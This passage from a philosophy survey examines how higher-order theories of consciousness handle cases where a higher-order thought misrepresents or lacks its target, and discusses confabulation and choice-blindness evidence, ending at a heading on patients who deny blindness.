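The horse example also shows the limits of the argument, because being a horse and being an animal are distinct properties, yet nothing can be a horse without being an animal. The argument also assumes that consciousness involves a representation of the state's other properties, since only a representation can be wrong. Jesse Prinz need not accept this, because he thinks that a sensation becomes conscious when attention modulates it in the right way. But Gennaro and Kriegel do accept it, so they need a reason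 for thinking that the representation cannot be wrong, or that no experience results when it is. Rosenthal allows that a theorist with an independent reason could add to a higher-order theory the claim that such errors never occur. He doubts that this would satisfy the critics, who think that a good theory would rule out the errors by itself.

Weisberg and Rosenthal also try to explain why such errors seem impossible. A person is normally unaware of her higher-order thought, so her awareness of seeing red seems to involve no step at which she could be mistaken. Touch can show that a stick that looks bent in water is straight, but she has no second sense with which to check her awareness of seeing red. She would therefore find the error hard to imagine whether or not it ever happened. This explanation weakens the intuition as evidence against the appearance view, but it gives no reason to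 think that people make such errors.

### Block's contradiction

Block's paper "The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness is Defunct" appeared in 2011. Its central argument is about the empty case:

1. The woman has a suitable higher-order thought that she is seeing red. She is in no visual state, and she has no further thought about her thought.
2. What it is like for her is just what it is like in the accurate case, so she is in a conscious state.
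3. By the transitivity principle, a state is conscious only if she is suitably aware of it, which on Rosenthal's theory requires a higher-order thought about it.
4. Her thought is about a visual state of red, and that state does not exist. A state has to exist to be conscious.
5. Her thought does exist, but no higher-order thought is about it.
6. So she is in no conscious state, which contradicts the second step.

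Her other states make no difference, since none of them would explain why it is like seeing red for her.

Neander had complained that the appearance view gives the first-order state too small a role. Rosenthal accepts that consequence, but a theorist cannot accept a contradiction. If the theory implies that a person with an empty thought both is and is not in a conscious state, something is wrong with the theory, even if empty thoughts never occur in real brains.

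Block directed the argument at ambitious theories of phenomenal consciousness, as opposed to modest theories, which explain only a different kind of consciousness. According to *Phenomenally HOT*, a blog post about a seminar that Block taught with David Carmel at New York University, a modest theorist can agree with Block that a sensation may be phenomenally conscious even when the person is not aware of it in the way that higher-order theorists require. A higher-order thought then does not have to produce any experience, so an empty one is not a problem for the modest theory.

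The no-consciousness reply removes the contradiction without giving up the theory's ambition. If there is nothing it is like for the woman, she is in no conscious state. The theorist can then keep the transitivity principle and the ordinary assumption that a conscious state must exist, and give up only the claim that a suitable thought is sufficient for consciousness. For Rosenthal, that is a major concession, because he thinks consciousness is simply how one's mental life appears, and it appears to the woman that she is seeing red. He and his allies have therefore looked for the mistake elsewhere in the argument.

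### States that do not exist

Rosenthal's earliest answer was to reject the fourth step by holding that the conscious state in the empty case is merely notional. Weisberg and Rosenthal now extend this answer to every case. They hold that the target of a higher-order thought is always an *intentional object*, which is whatever the thought is about, whether or not it exists. Following Gilbert Harman, they argue that there is a decent sense in which Macbeth is aware of a dagger, although there is no dagger. In the same sense, the woman is aware of a visual state of red, and the transitivity principle requires only that she be aware of herself as being in a state.

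According to Gottlieb, Weisberg accepts the consequence that a state that does not exist can have the property of being conscious. This consequence is less troubling than it sounds. When people call Santa Claus jolly, the only facts involved are about the people and their stories. Likewise, calling the woman's missing visual state conscious may just mean that she represents herself as being in it. But then the fact that matters is about the woman, and it would be clearer to say so directly.

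Rosenthal's later answer comes closer to this. In 2011 he described the phrase "is in a conscious state" as nonextensional. A phrase is nonextensional in this sense if it can be true of someone even though the thing it mentions does not exist, just as a child can be looking for a unicorn although there are no unicorns. On Rosenthal's reading, "she is in a conscious state of seeing red" means that she is suitably aware of herself as seeing red, and it does not imply that she sees red. So even if Block is right that none of the woman's existing states is conscious, it is still true that she is in a conscious state.

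This removes the contradiction, but it is an unusual way to understand the phrase. If someone is in an expensive hotel, there is a hotel that she is in. Rosenthal needs "conscious" to work more like "supposed", since a man with a supposed illness may have no illness. He has a reason to read the word this way, because he thinks a conscious state is one that a person is aware of herself as being in. Block does not share that reason, so he will not find the reading natural, but he can't accuse Rosenthal of inconsistency.

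### Conscious people and conscious states

Berger prefers to say that only individuals are conscious. He argues that if a man were somehow directly aware of his sister's pain, that would not make her pain conscious. So the transitivity principle has to be about being aware of *oneself* as being in a state, and strictly speaking, one is aware of oneself.

This allows Berger to accept Wilberg's point that nobody can be aware of something that doesn't exist. A person can still be aware of an existing thing as other than it is, as when a shopper is aware of a red apple as green. In the empty case, the woman is aware of herself, and she exists, but she is mistakenly aware of herself as being in a state that she is not in.

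Berger would reject Block's inference that if there is something it is like for the woman, then a conscious state must exist. On Berger's view, she is conscious because she has a suitable thought, and the thought need not be conscious. Berger and Brown compare this with anger. A man is angry because he is in a state of anger, but the state is not angry. They also point out that Aristotle and Locke rarely described mental states as conscious, and that Nagel introduced the phrase "what it is like" by asking what it is like to be a certain organism.

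A drawback of Berger's view is its less natural account of how an unconscious perception becomes conscious. When the distracted driver starts to notice the road, most people would say that her perception has changed from unconscious to conscious. On Berger's view, nothing about the perception has to change, and she simply becomes aware of herself as seeing the road. He can still say that her perception became conscious if he means only that. Block's charge of incoherence then fails, but Neander's complaint remains, because the driver would have had the same experience if she had been aware of herself as seeing a road without seeing one.

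### The higher-order thought as the experience

Brown accepts the option that Block's fifth step excludes. He argued in 2015, and again in a 2025 book, that the phenomenally conscious state is the higher-order thought itself. He calls this the *HOROR theory*, for "higher-order representation of a representation". In the empty case, the thought exists, it is about seeing red, and its content gives the woman's experience its character. A conscious state therefore exists, so Brown does not need nonexistent states or an unusual reading of "in a conscious state".

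But the woman is not aware of her thought, so Brown has to separate two properties that Rosenthal treats as the same: being a state that the subject is aware of, and being a state that there is something it is like to be in. He applies the transitivity principle only to the first. According to Berger and Brown, he keeps a weaker version for the second, on which people have an experience only if they are aware of themselves as having a certain mental life.

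Weisberg and Rosenthal object that on Brown's view there is never anything it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. Yet conscious pains are among the clearest examples of phenomenally conscious states. They also find it hard to see why the theory still counts as higher-order. A higher-order theory is supposed to explain why a state is conscious by appealing to another state that represents it, and nothing represents the state that Brown calls conscious.

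Gottlieb, who defends a similar position, replies that the conscious state is about the subject's own mind, whereas first-order theorists think that states about the world are enough. That difference seems sufficient for the view to count as a higher-order theory. He also argues that people call their pains conscious because the pain is the state they seem to themselves to be in, and they are unaware of the thought that makes it seem so. But this explanation depends on that thought, and critics will ask why they should believe in an experience located in a state that nobody notices.

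Byrne objected that the appearance view really has only one level. Brown in effect accepts this description but denies that it is an objection. His version is the most straightforward because he openly identifies the existing state that alone accounts for the experience. It is also the most exposed to Byrne's next question, which is why a thought about seeing red should be able to account for the experience when a visual state of red cannot.

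### Intrinsic and extrinsic notions of consciousness

According to Weisberg, the misrepresentation objection appeals to people who already have an *intrinsic* notion of consciousness, on which a state has its felt quality because of its own internal nature, whatever its connections to other things. The transitivity principle expresses an *extrinsic* notion, on which a state is conscious because of its connections, for instance because the subject is aware of it. Someone with an intrinsic notion will assume that the redness of the woman's experience must belong to some state she is actually in, and will be puzzled when no such state turns up, whereas someone who starts from the transitivity principle has no reason to expect one.

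Both sides claim support from Nagel, who wrote that an organism has conscious states if there is something it is like for that organism. Weisberg says that defenders of the intrinsic notion emphasise "something", which they take to be a quality of the state. He emphasises "for that organism", which he takes to mean that the organism is aware of its states. Block accused him of abusing the notion of what it is like. Weisberg (2011) replied that he was indeed abusing Block's notion, but that the incoherence arises only for those who adopt that notion.

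The diagnosis fits Levine's objection better than it fits Block's. None of the six steps in Block's argument mentions an intrinsic quality. The argument requires that a conscious state exist, which someone can accept while thinking that consciousness is entirely relational. Being an uncle, for example, is a relational property, but a person has to exist to be an uncle. Weisberg can still use Rosenthal's readings of "conscious state", but he has to defend them on their own merits and can't dismiss everyone who rejects them as a believer in intrinsic qualities.

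### Farrell and Gottlieb on changing the subject

Jonathan Farrell restated the contradiction so that it depends openly on how we understand talk about what experiences are like. Farrell, in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, uses four premises, where M is a mental state such as seeing red:

- M is conscious, and the subject is not in M.
- If M is conscious, there is something it is like for her to be in M.
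- If there is something it is like for her to be in M, then what it is like to be in M is part of what it is like for her now.
- If what it is like to be in M is part of what it is like for her now, then she is in M.

Together they imply that she is in M and that she is not.

Farrell thinks higher-order theorists can't reject the third premise by appealing to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary seems to be a counterexample because there is something it is like for her to see red, which is why she has something to learn, but she is not having that experience now. Farrell understands the ordinary claim about Mary to mean that she has the experience whenever she sees red. But higher-order theorists think she could see red unconsciously and have no experience.

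They must therefore reject the fourth premise and say that someone can have what it is like to be in pain without being in pain. Farrell thinks this departs from what people normally mean, since having what it is like to be in pain seems to be just what being in pain is. Rosenthal can say it only because he takes "there is something it is like to be in M" to mean that one represents oneself as being in M. Nagel can't have meant that, because Armstrong's higher-order theory was among the physicalist theories he was criticising. Farrell concludes that the higher-order theorist has changed the subject, and that the supposedly ambitious theory is really a modest one.

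Gottlieb rejects the first premise, distinguishing two meanings of "M is conscious." It might mean that M has the property of being conscious. Gottlieb agrees with Berger that only subjects have that property, so on this meaning the premise is false. Or it might mean that M is the state that makes there be something it is like for the subject. In the empty case, the higher-order state does this, as Brown holds, so the premise is false again. The woman still has an experience, but the theorist doesn't have to attribute it to a state she isn't in.

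Gottlieb also denies that this changes the subject. Nagel's formula is about what it takes for an organism to have conscious states, while Farrell's version is about what it takes for a state to be conscious. Byrne and Jeff Speaks, who both reject higher-order theories, do not treat it as obvious that consciousness belongs to states or experiences. If they can doubt this and still be discussing consciousness, defenders of higher-order theories can too.

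Gottlieb seems to have the stronger argument on the charge of changing the subject, but he does not fully answer Farrell's point about pain. Farrell notes that a critic could add to the first premise that what it is like to be in M is occurring. Gottlieb would have to deny this too, and he says that what occurs goes with the higher-order state. The same must then hold when the woman's thought is accurate, so even in an ordinary migraine, the throbbing goes with the thought about the migraine and not with the migraine itself. This may be true, but it is a surprising claim about pain, even after a careful reading of Nagel.

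Berger and Brown reply to Farrell differently. They accept his first premise and reject the third and fourth. In their view, he should have said that a person has the experience that goes with M when she is *consciously* in M, which requires only a suitable thought. Mary's seeing red unconsciously then doesn't conflict with the ordinary claim about what seeing red is like for her. So Gottlieb rejects a premise that Berger and Brown accept, although he builds on their work and all three agree about how things are for the woman.

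### What is not verbal

Berger and Brown regard it as "effectively interchangeable" to say that the person is conscious, that the represented state is, or that the thought is. Weisberg and Rosenthal likewise suspect that their dispute with Brown may be terminological. This seems right for the empty case, since on all these views the woman's thought gives her an experience of red without any contribution from a visual state.

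Part of the dispute with Wilberg may be verbal too. He grants that it seems to the woman that she sees red. If he and Berger mean the same thing by "seem", they are describing the same situation in different words.

But the two sides may not mean the same thing. Berger, in *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists*, explains that on Rosenthal's theory the seeming is normally nonconscious. Wilberg could therefore say that a nonconscious seeming need not feel like anything, and that it becomes an experience only if there is an existing visual state. Gennaro denies outright that the woman has an experience, so here the two sides disagree about what happens to her, not only about what to call it.

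The appearance view therefore needs to explain how a thought could be enough for experience. Jesse Mulder objected in 2016 that many representations, such as the information about edges in a person's retina, don't make anything seem any way to anyone. Berger agrees but replies that Rosenthal already restricts which thoughts count. Thinking about Napoleon doesn't make anyone aware of him unless they think of him as present. Similarly, a suitable higher-order thought represents the person as being in a certain state now.

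Even so, thinking that the Eiffel Tower is in front of you is very different from seeing it. Gottlieb argued in 2015 that no thought has the vivid, direct character of seeing, so a higher-order thought cannot account for it. Picciuto added in 2017 that people see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for. Berger and Brown answer that a state does not need to have the properties of the experience it produces. On their view, the thought represents the woman as being in a *visual* state with sensory qualities, which is why her experience is like seeing. She can represent a shade she has no concept for by comparing it with another, for example as slightly darker than the red next to it.

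The reply about shades is reasonable, at least for shades that she can compare. The other reply mostly restates the theory. Berger and Brown say that ordinary thoughts can produce such vivid experience because this is what theorists posit them to do. They cite Adam Pautz, who holds that experiences are a kind of representation and that such an identity needs no explanation. Perhaps the identity needs no explanation, but it does need support. We accept that water is H₂O because this explains so much about how water behaves, and anyone who identifies experience with a certain kind of thought needs similar support. Gennaro's account at least includes sensory information to supply the vividness, though he must still explain why that information produces no experience without a thought.

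Suppose that a woman is looking at a red wall with an accurate higher-order thought about her visual state, and that something abolishes the visual state but leaves the thought as it was. According to the appearance view, nothing changes for her, whereas the no-consciousness reply implies that her experience of red disappears. Berger and Brown, following the appearance view, conclude that the brain activity underlying experience is the activity underlying suitable higher-order thoughts. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that even occasional cases in which people misrepresent their own states would strongly support higher-order theories, since other theories probably leave no room for them. To favour the appearance view over Gennaro's or Wilberg's, however, the cases would also have to show that people experience what they wrongly represent.

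## Views on which both states shape the experience

Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, describe a view they call *joint determination*, on which first-order and higher-order states together fix what an experience is like. They don't fully commit themselves to it. On this view, if the woman looking at the red wall lost her visual state but kept her higher-order thought, she might have a sense of seeing something coloured that has no particular colour. Picciuto and Sam Coleman also give both states a role, but on their theories the higher-order state quotes the first-order state, much as a sentence can quote a word.

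### Pointing to a first-order state

On the appearance view, the woman experiences red because her thought contains the concept of red. Lau and Brown discuss a version of joint determination, extending a theory Lau published in 2008, in which the higher-order state has no colour in its content. It represents something like "I am vividly perceiving the content of first-order representation F", where F is her visual state of red. The higher-order state determines how vivid the experience is, and the visual state supplies the specific colour. Lau and Brown compare this with Newtonian physics, in which an object's acceleration depends on both the force on it and its mass.

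On joint determination, the visual state causes the higher-order state and also partly constitutes the experience, so it has to be present each time the experience occurs. Lau and Brown note that on Rosenthal's account people also need sensations to acquire the concepts they use in their higher-order thoughts, but not once they have those concepts.

One can still say that the content of the higher-order state fixes the experience, provided "content" includes what the state refers to. Two people in different kitchens can both think "that cup is chipped" about different cups. Similarly, two higher-order states could be alike in themselves, yet one could yield an experience of red and the other an experience of green, because they refer to different visual states.

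Giving vividness a separate source might help to explain a contrast that Brown, Lau and LeDoux describe in *The Misunderstood Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*. A person who keeps a few abstract shapes in mind for several seconds doesn't confuse this with seeing them, although she can use the information about the shapes in both cases. The paper suggests that the difference lies in higher-order processes. On joint determination, she would represent herself as vividly perceiving the shapes only when she sees them. However, her first-order states may also be weaker when she is remembering the shapes, so the contrast is only suggestive.

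On this view, the mismatch case can't arise in its original form. A woman in a green visual state can't have a higher-order state that wrongly represents it as red, because the higher-order state doesn't represent colours. She experiences green, though she can still be wrong about how well she is seeing it. Lau and Brown don't think this alone makes the view superior, since higher-order theorists have other answers to the mismatch case. They suspect the strongest reason for the view is empirical. If higher-order states depend on prefrontal cortex, activity there may be too coarse to capture every shade people experience. They leave this open, partly because a thought that represents colours by comparing them, as Rosenthal proposes, would need less capacity.

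### Weak and missing targets

Suppose the woman's visual state carries only rough information about colour and shape, but her higher-order state represents her as seeing vividly. She would then have a vivid experience with little detail. She might feel that she sees an object clearly and still do badly when asked to pick out its shade. Lau and Brown apply this idea to experiments in which people report seeing more in places they are not attending to, although they are no better at detecting or identifying what is there.

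If someone has no first-order visual state, her higher-order state refers to nothing. Lau and Brown think she would still have an experience, because she still represents herself as vividly perceiving. She would be confident that she had seen the object's colour, but might be unable to name it because the experience itself would contain no specific colour. They call this "fake phenomenology", in which it is like experiencing a determinate colour although she experiences none. Separate first-order states can specify shape and colour, so she might lack only the one for colour and see a round thing of no particular colour. If every relevant first-order state were missing, she would have only a sense of seeing something. Lau and Brown suspect that peripheral vision is often like this.

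As with Wilberg's apple, it isn't obvious that such an experience is possible. Rosenthal defends a milder kind of unspecific experience, in which someone who glances at a crowd may experience some shirts as red and others as blue, but not as any exact shade. Block objected in 2011 that there is no reason to think anyone can experience red without experiencing some shade of red, and that there is no experience of colour in general. Rosenthal replies that Block has confused the visual state, which probably does have an exact shade, with what it is like for the person. But he finds it more plausible that people can't experience colour in general than that they can't experience red in general.

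Elsewhere, Block accepts a version of the claim that experience can be generic without being specific. He rejects what he calls the "photographic fallacy", the principle that a pictorial representation must specify the relevant details. A pencil sketch of a man in a coat, for example, does not specify the coat's colour.

Unspecific experience is therefore probably possible in some form, but the crowd example doesn't support joint determination. As Rosenthal describes it, the visual states are specific and only the person's awareness of them is vague. If the details of an experience came from the visual states, she should experience the exact shades. A defender of joint determination would have to say that the visual states are vague too, or that the higher-order state draws on only some of their content.

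### What joint determination gives up

Lau and Brown concede that joint determination explains less than the appearance view. On the appearance view, a person in pain has a thought that applies the concept of pain to her, and this is supposed to explain why she seems to herself to be in pain. On joint determination, the higher-order state only refers to the pain, and it is unclear how being referred to could make the pain conscious. They also ask why the higher-order state doesn't just represent the pain or colour itself. Limited capacity in prefrontal cortex would explain that, but not what referring contributes.

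If a sense of seeing something remains in the empty case, where there is no first-order state, the higher-order state must produce it alone. Lau and Brown also concede that this is close to Brown's HOROR theory. But they still allow a first-order state to be phenomenally conscious when it exists and the higher-order state refers to it, which Brown's theory never does.

They also think this protects the transitivity principle from Block's argument. When the target is missing, joint determination does not imply that a nonexistent state is conscious. But Kriegel's puzzle about which state is conscious remains, because the woman has some experience and is unaware of the only state that could account for it. Byrne's complaint that the theory has only one level also still partly applies, since a single state is enough for an experience, though not for an experience of red.

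### Quoting a first-order state

In 2002, David Papineau proposed that people think about their conscious experiences using concepts that contain those experiences, as the quotation "swan" contains a word. He wanted to explain, without giving up physicalism, why Mary seems to learn something when she leaves her black-and-white room. He later abandoned the proposal, but Picciuto uses it to explain what makes a state conscious. Picciuto sees no reason why such concepts should apply only to states that are already conscious. On his theory, a person first has a nonconscious visual state of red, then a thought with the structure "this state: ___". The visual state itself fills the blank, and the completed thought is the conscious state.

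Unlike Kriegel's theory, Picciuto's has no separate representation of the visual state that could fail to match it. If the visual state is green, green fills the blank, so a mismatch is impossible. He explains ordinary mistakes about experience differently. Someone who expects cola and unknowingly sips orange juice may take a pleasant taste for an unpleasant one. Picciuto thinks the person misclassified the taste at the first-order level, before it became conscious.

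Coleman proposes a similar theory because he objects to the appearance view. He argues that if the woman's experience would be the same without her visual state, then she was never really conscious of that state, even when it existed. He imagines a gallery that projects a perfect hologram of a painting over the painting itself. Someone steals the painting overnight, and visitors notice no difference because they still see the hologram. But this means they were seeing only the hologram before the theft too. Coleman thinks that higher-order thoughts, as Rosenthal describes them, screen off first-order states in the same way.

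Coleman's alternative is a thought that is only a frame, roughly "This state is present: ___", with the visual state in the gap. The frame has no sensory content that could conflict with the visual state. Coleman says the frame displays the state without representing it, whereas on Picciuto's theory the quotational thought also represents the state as one's own. Picciuto adds that one brain state need not physically surround the other. We could quote a word by underlining it instead of putting quotation marks around it, and the word would still be part of what we had written.

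When there is no visual state, nothing fills the gap. Coleman compares this to empty quotation marks, which quote nothing. The frame could at most make the woman aware of nothing, which he thinks is not awareness. On Picciuto's theory, the quotational thought can't exist without the state that forms part of it. Both theories therefore imply that she has no experience. But Picciuto allows imagination or memory to supply the missing part. A woman with nothing red in front of her could consciously experience red if she recreated a visual state of red, though this would no longer be an empty case.

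Coleman's argument about the unfilled frame is not conclusive, because the frame still seems to represent that a state is present. On joint determination, a higher-order state with little more content than that is enough for a bare sense of seeing something. Coleman replies that an unfilled frame isn't a genuine thought, but we can't assess this without knowing more about what mental quotation is.

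### Rosenthal's objections to quotation

Rosenthal doubts that anyone can give a helpful explanation of mental quotation. His target is Coleman, but most of his objections also apply to Picciuto. We understand quotation from language, and he thinks the familiar kinds are poor models. In the sentence "'Swan' has four letters", the quotation names a word, and the word's usual meaning plays no part. If a thought quoted a visual quality in this way, the quality would contribute nothing of its own. Direct speech seems a better model, because a journalist who quotes a minister both refers to the minister's words and exhibits them. But it is unclear how direct speech does both, so we can't use it to explain how a thought would.

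Rosenthal also considers whether the mind inserts a visual quality into a thought. Kriegel gives the example of a bridge with "under construction" painted on it, where the bridge and the words together convey that this bridge is under construction. Even if thoughts worked like this, the completed thought could make the woman aware of being in a certain kind of state only by representing her as being in it, so Coleman's view would still need representation.

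The most difficult question for both theories is whether the red in the thought is a copy of the red in the visual state. If it is, something has to guarantee that the two match, or mismatches are possible again. If it is the same occurrence of red, defenders must explain how it can belong to both the visual state and the thought.

Picciuto and Coleman clearly mean that the visual state and the part of the thought are the same occurrence. This is not contradictory, since a brick can be a thing in its own right and also part of a wall. But we know how a bricklayer joins a brick to a wall, and neither Picciuto nor Coleman can say in detail how a thought comes to include a visual state. Rosenthal allows that there may be good answers to such questions, but he insists that we need reasons to believe them other than that they would give the theory's defenders the result they want.

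Finally, Rosenthal argues that Coleman's complaint about screening off begs the question. When someone is aware of a table, the table is not part of her mental state, and Rosenthal sees no reason why awareness of her own visual state should be different. A strong causal connection between her visual state and her thought would explain why they usually agree. This is a good reply to Coleman, but Picciuto has another reason for appealing to quotation, which is that it rules out mismatches. Rosenthal thinks mismatches do occur, and if he is right, a theory that makes them impossible is false. Picciuto would have to show that each apparent mismatch is really a first-order mistake, as he says of the orange juice.

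### Predictions for the empty case

Joint determination is a partial version of the no-consciousness reply. It implies that the woman with no visual state does not experience red but does experience something. Like the appearance view, it implies that a higher-order state that represents her as seeing better than she is makes the experience itself more vivid. The quotation theories give the full no-consciousness reply to the empty case and do not need it for the mismatch case, because they rule that case out. Gennaro's conditions about partial matches also allow part of an experience to remain, but only if there is a first-order state to match.

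The table shows what each view seems to imply about a woman whose visual state of red weakens or disappears while her higher-order state changes as little as the view allows.

| View | Weak visual state | No visual state |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance view | ordinary experience of red | ordinary experience of red |
| Joint determination | imprecise colour, possibly vivid | sense of seeing something, with no particular colour |
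| Picciuto's quotation theory | as imprecise as the visual state, and probably as faint | no experience, because there can be no quotational thought |
| Coleman's quotation theory | as imprecise as the visual state, and probably as faint | no experience, even if an unfilled frame occurs |

If someone had a detailed experience of a particular face without any first-order state representing a face, that would count against every view in the table except the appearance view. Some patients with damage to primary visual cortex report detailed hallucinations. Lau and Brown say that defenders of joint determination must hold that these patients still have some first-order states, perhaps impoverished ones.

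A vivid but unspecific experience would count against the quotation theories, at least if there were no first-order state, but it would not show that joint determination is true. Lau and Brown point out that a standard higher-order theorist can also explain such an experience by supposing that the higher-order state represents less detail when the first-order state is weak or missing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find out what the higher-order state represented, as well as whether the first-order state was present.

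## Whether reports of experience can decide the matter

Researchers can't observe a higher-order thought directly. They mostly learn what people experience by asking them or having them press a button. If the woman in the empty case says she sees red, defenders of the appearance view will believe her, while Wilberg and Gennaro will not. Findings from neuroscience can favour one side only if we have a reason, independent of this dispute, to believe or doubt such reports.

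### The same words or a missing report

When someone says that she sees a red apple, Berger takes her words to signal that it appears to her that she sees one. On a higher-order theory, her report is therefore evidence about her higher-order thought first, and about her experience only if the two occur together. Everyone in the debate thinks they normally do, but they disagree about whether they still do when the thought has no target.

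Wilberg's view is hard to test because he and Rosenthal both predict that the woman may say she sees red. More careful questions won't help, because her answers about how vivid the red is, or whether she is only guessing, will also depend on how she represents her own state.

A defender of the reply could say instead that the mistaken state never affects her speech. On the causal reading, for example, the thought doesn't form. The reply has a similar implication if people can report only their conscious states, a common assumption that Berger endorses. An error that prevents the experience should then also prevent the report.

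| Case | Appearance view | Reply, if the thought drives reports | Reply, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch (green state, "I am seeing red") | says "red" and experiences red | says "red" but experiences no colour | reports no colour, but may guess "green" correctly |
| Empty (no visual state, "I am seeing red") | says "red" and experiences red | says "red" but has no experience | reports nothing |

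In the last column, only the mismatch case would look odd to an observer. The woman's eyes and attention are normal and her visual system registers the green of a leaf, yet she says the leaf has no colour for her. If a researcher made her guess the colour, she would probably do well. In the empty case she has no visual state and reports none, so she looks like anyone else who isn't seeing red.

If errors of this kind were common, people should often have gaps in their reported experience that nothing in their eyes or visual cortex explains. Few people complain of such gaps, but this is only weak evidence against them. Michel, Gao and colleagues argue in *When visual metacognition fails* that people notice a loss of vision only by detecting a mismatch between what they expect to see and what they receive, and that this process often fails. Brief gaps could therefore easily escape notice, but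 researchers could look for them by asking people about a stimulus as soon as it appears.

Blindsight looks much like such a gap, but higher-order theorists already attribute it to a missing higher-order thought. To support the no-consciousness reply, researchers would have to find a patient who has a higher-order thought that is inaccurate. If the thought doesn't affect what the patient says, it is hard to see how they could identify such a patient.

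They also disagree about whether the gap in blindsight is real. Ian Phillips argues that the patients have degraded but conscious vision, and say they saw nothing because they are cautious about what counts as seeing. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that this may explain some studies, and that some patients keep some awareness of certain stimuli. But they argue that in other cases awareness is clearly more impaired than the ability to detect or discriminate. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose among four answers, from no experience to a clear one, although the paper does not rule out unconscious perception. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* mentions patients who are aware of "something" that doesn't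 look like anything they would normally see. A patient who has to choose between "seen" and "not seen" may well answer "not seen" after such an experience.

Fahrenfort and colleagues argued in 2025 that people's answers on graded scales also depend on where they set their threshold for reporting an experience. Sandberg and Overgaard, in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, reject the conclusion that this makes such scales invalid. In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort and colleagues explain that they are concerned with studies that sort brain recordings by participants' answers and then treat the sorted groups as real subjective states. An apparent gap in experience, even with matching brain data, could therefore partly reflect caution in answering.

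### Making up a story without knowing it

Most of the debate has been about the other possibility, that people in empty cases do report experiences. If they do, Wilberg has to disbelieve sincere people. He defends this by pointing out that someone who "unwittingly makes up a story, or applies a theory" when describing her experience may say something that doesn't correspond to it at all.

Berger replies that Wilberg gives no evidence for this, and that "unwittingly" could mean two things. One is that the person applies a theory to herself consciously, but in an offhand way. Suppose a man feels fine when a friend asks him what is wrong. He answers that nothing is wrong, then starts to wonder, and perhaps concludes that he is upset after all. His conclusion may be false, or it may reveal distress that was not conscious until then. Either way, his first answer correctly described how he felt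 at the time.

The person might instead apply the theory nonconsciously, so that she seems to herself simply to notice what she is experiencing. Berger sees no reason to think that her conscious state would then differ from the one she seems to be in. Many appearances may depend on nonconscious theorising, and this would not make them any less conscious.

Berger is right about the first kind of story. That kind would not help Wilberg anyway, because higher-order thought theorists already exclude thoughts that seem to their subject to come from inference. Berger's reply about the second kind is less persuasive, because it assumes that a person's conscious state is whichever state she directly seems to herself to be in, and Wilberg denies this for empty cases. But Wilberg does need an example of a person who describes her present experience directly and sincerely, and whom we have good reason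 to think mistaken, apart from the fact that her first-order state is missing.

### Denying what people say at the time

Lau and Brown think it would be outlandish to deny such sincere reports. They are arguing mainly against first-order theorists such as Block, but the argument applies equally to Wilberg and Gennaro. Lau and Brown compare the denial with Daniel Dennett's 1976 suggestion that people may have no experiences while dreaming and only seem to remember them on waking. Few philosophers have accepted this suggestion, though it has some plausibility because dreamers usually report their dreams afterwards. In the cases Lau and Brown discuss, such as hallucinations after brain damage, researchers can ask the person while the experience is supposedly happening. Lau and Brown ask "who are we to deny such claims?" if she says that she is vividly experiencing something right now.

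Lau and Brown add that these patients are cognitively largely intact, so they think we have no more reason to doubt them than to doubt ordinary people who say they are conscious. A hallucinating person is wrong about what is in front of her, but that is no reason to doubt that she is having an experience. They also think it is hard to argue that the experience does or doesn't occur without appealing at some point to what people say about it.

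Asking at the time rules out errors of memory, and choosing patients who reason normally rules out many others. But the woman could still be misjudging her own mind at that moment, which is what Wilberg suspects. He can doubt her report and still trust those of ordinary people. People who say they see red are normally in a visual state of red, and on his view that is why they are normally right. Such reports may not be reliable in the unusual conditions in which the visual state is missing.

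Still, Wilberg would be setting aside the reports because of his theory. Someone who believed that experience needed only the visual state could just as easily set aside the reports of blindsight patients. If each side may dismiss the reports that conflict with its theory, reports can't be evidence for anything. Wilberg therefore needs independent evidence that people are mistaken about their present experience in the way he supposes. The natural place to look for it is research on confabulation.

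### Reasons and past choices

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence that people make up explanations of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of several pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred those further to the right, and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it might have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

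These shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did. That doesn't mean they were wrong about what they were experiencing, because people don't necessarily experience the causes of their behaviour. Similarly, people can correctly report a headache while being wrong about its cause.

Some of their explanations did mention experience, however. *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation* (Lane and Liang 2008) reports that shoppers referred to qualities such as colour and texture, and tended to defend their answers even after learning that the pairs were the same. Suppose a woman said that the pair on the right felt smoother. She may have felt a difference, in which case her experience went beyond anything in the stockings, as the appearance view would allow. Or she may only have judged that there was a difference because she needed a reason for her choice, which would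 be closer to what Wilberg has in mind. We can't tell from the study which is right. Lane and Liang think that many studies of confabulation give no strong reason to believe that people experience what they make up, and that clinical definitions of confabulation seldom mention experience.

Experiments on *choice blindness* show that people also defend choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they often gave reasons that could not have influenced their original choice, such as a feature that only the rejected face had.

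Faces can look alike, and a person holding a photograph is describing the photograph more than her own mind. Hall, Johansson and colleagues used taste and smell in a later experiment, published in 2010. Shoppers in a supermarket tried two jams or smelled two teas and said which they preferred. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the jars, so the shoppers sampled the one they had rejected while explaining their choice. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

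This comes closer to present experience, because the shopper is tasting the jam as she talks. But her clear mistake is about the past, since she wrongly thinks this is the jam she preferred a moment ago. She could still be describing its present taste accurately. Wilberg would need a shopper who said she was tasting apple while her experience was of grapefruit or of nothing. If a shopper did say she was tasting apple, we would still have to decide whether her expectation had changed the taste or only her description of it.

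### Patients who deny that they are blind

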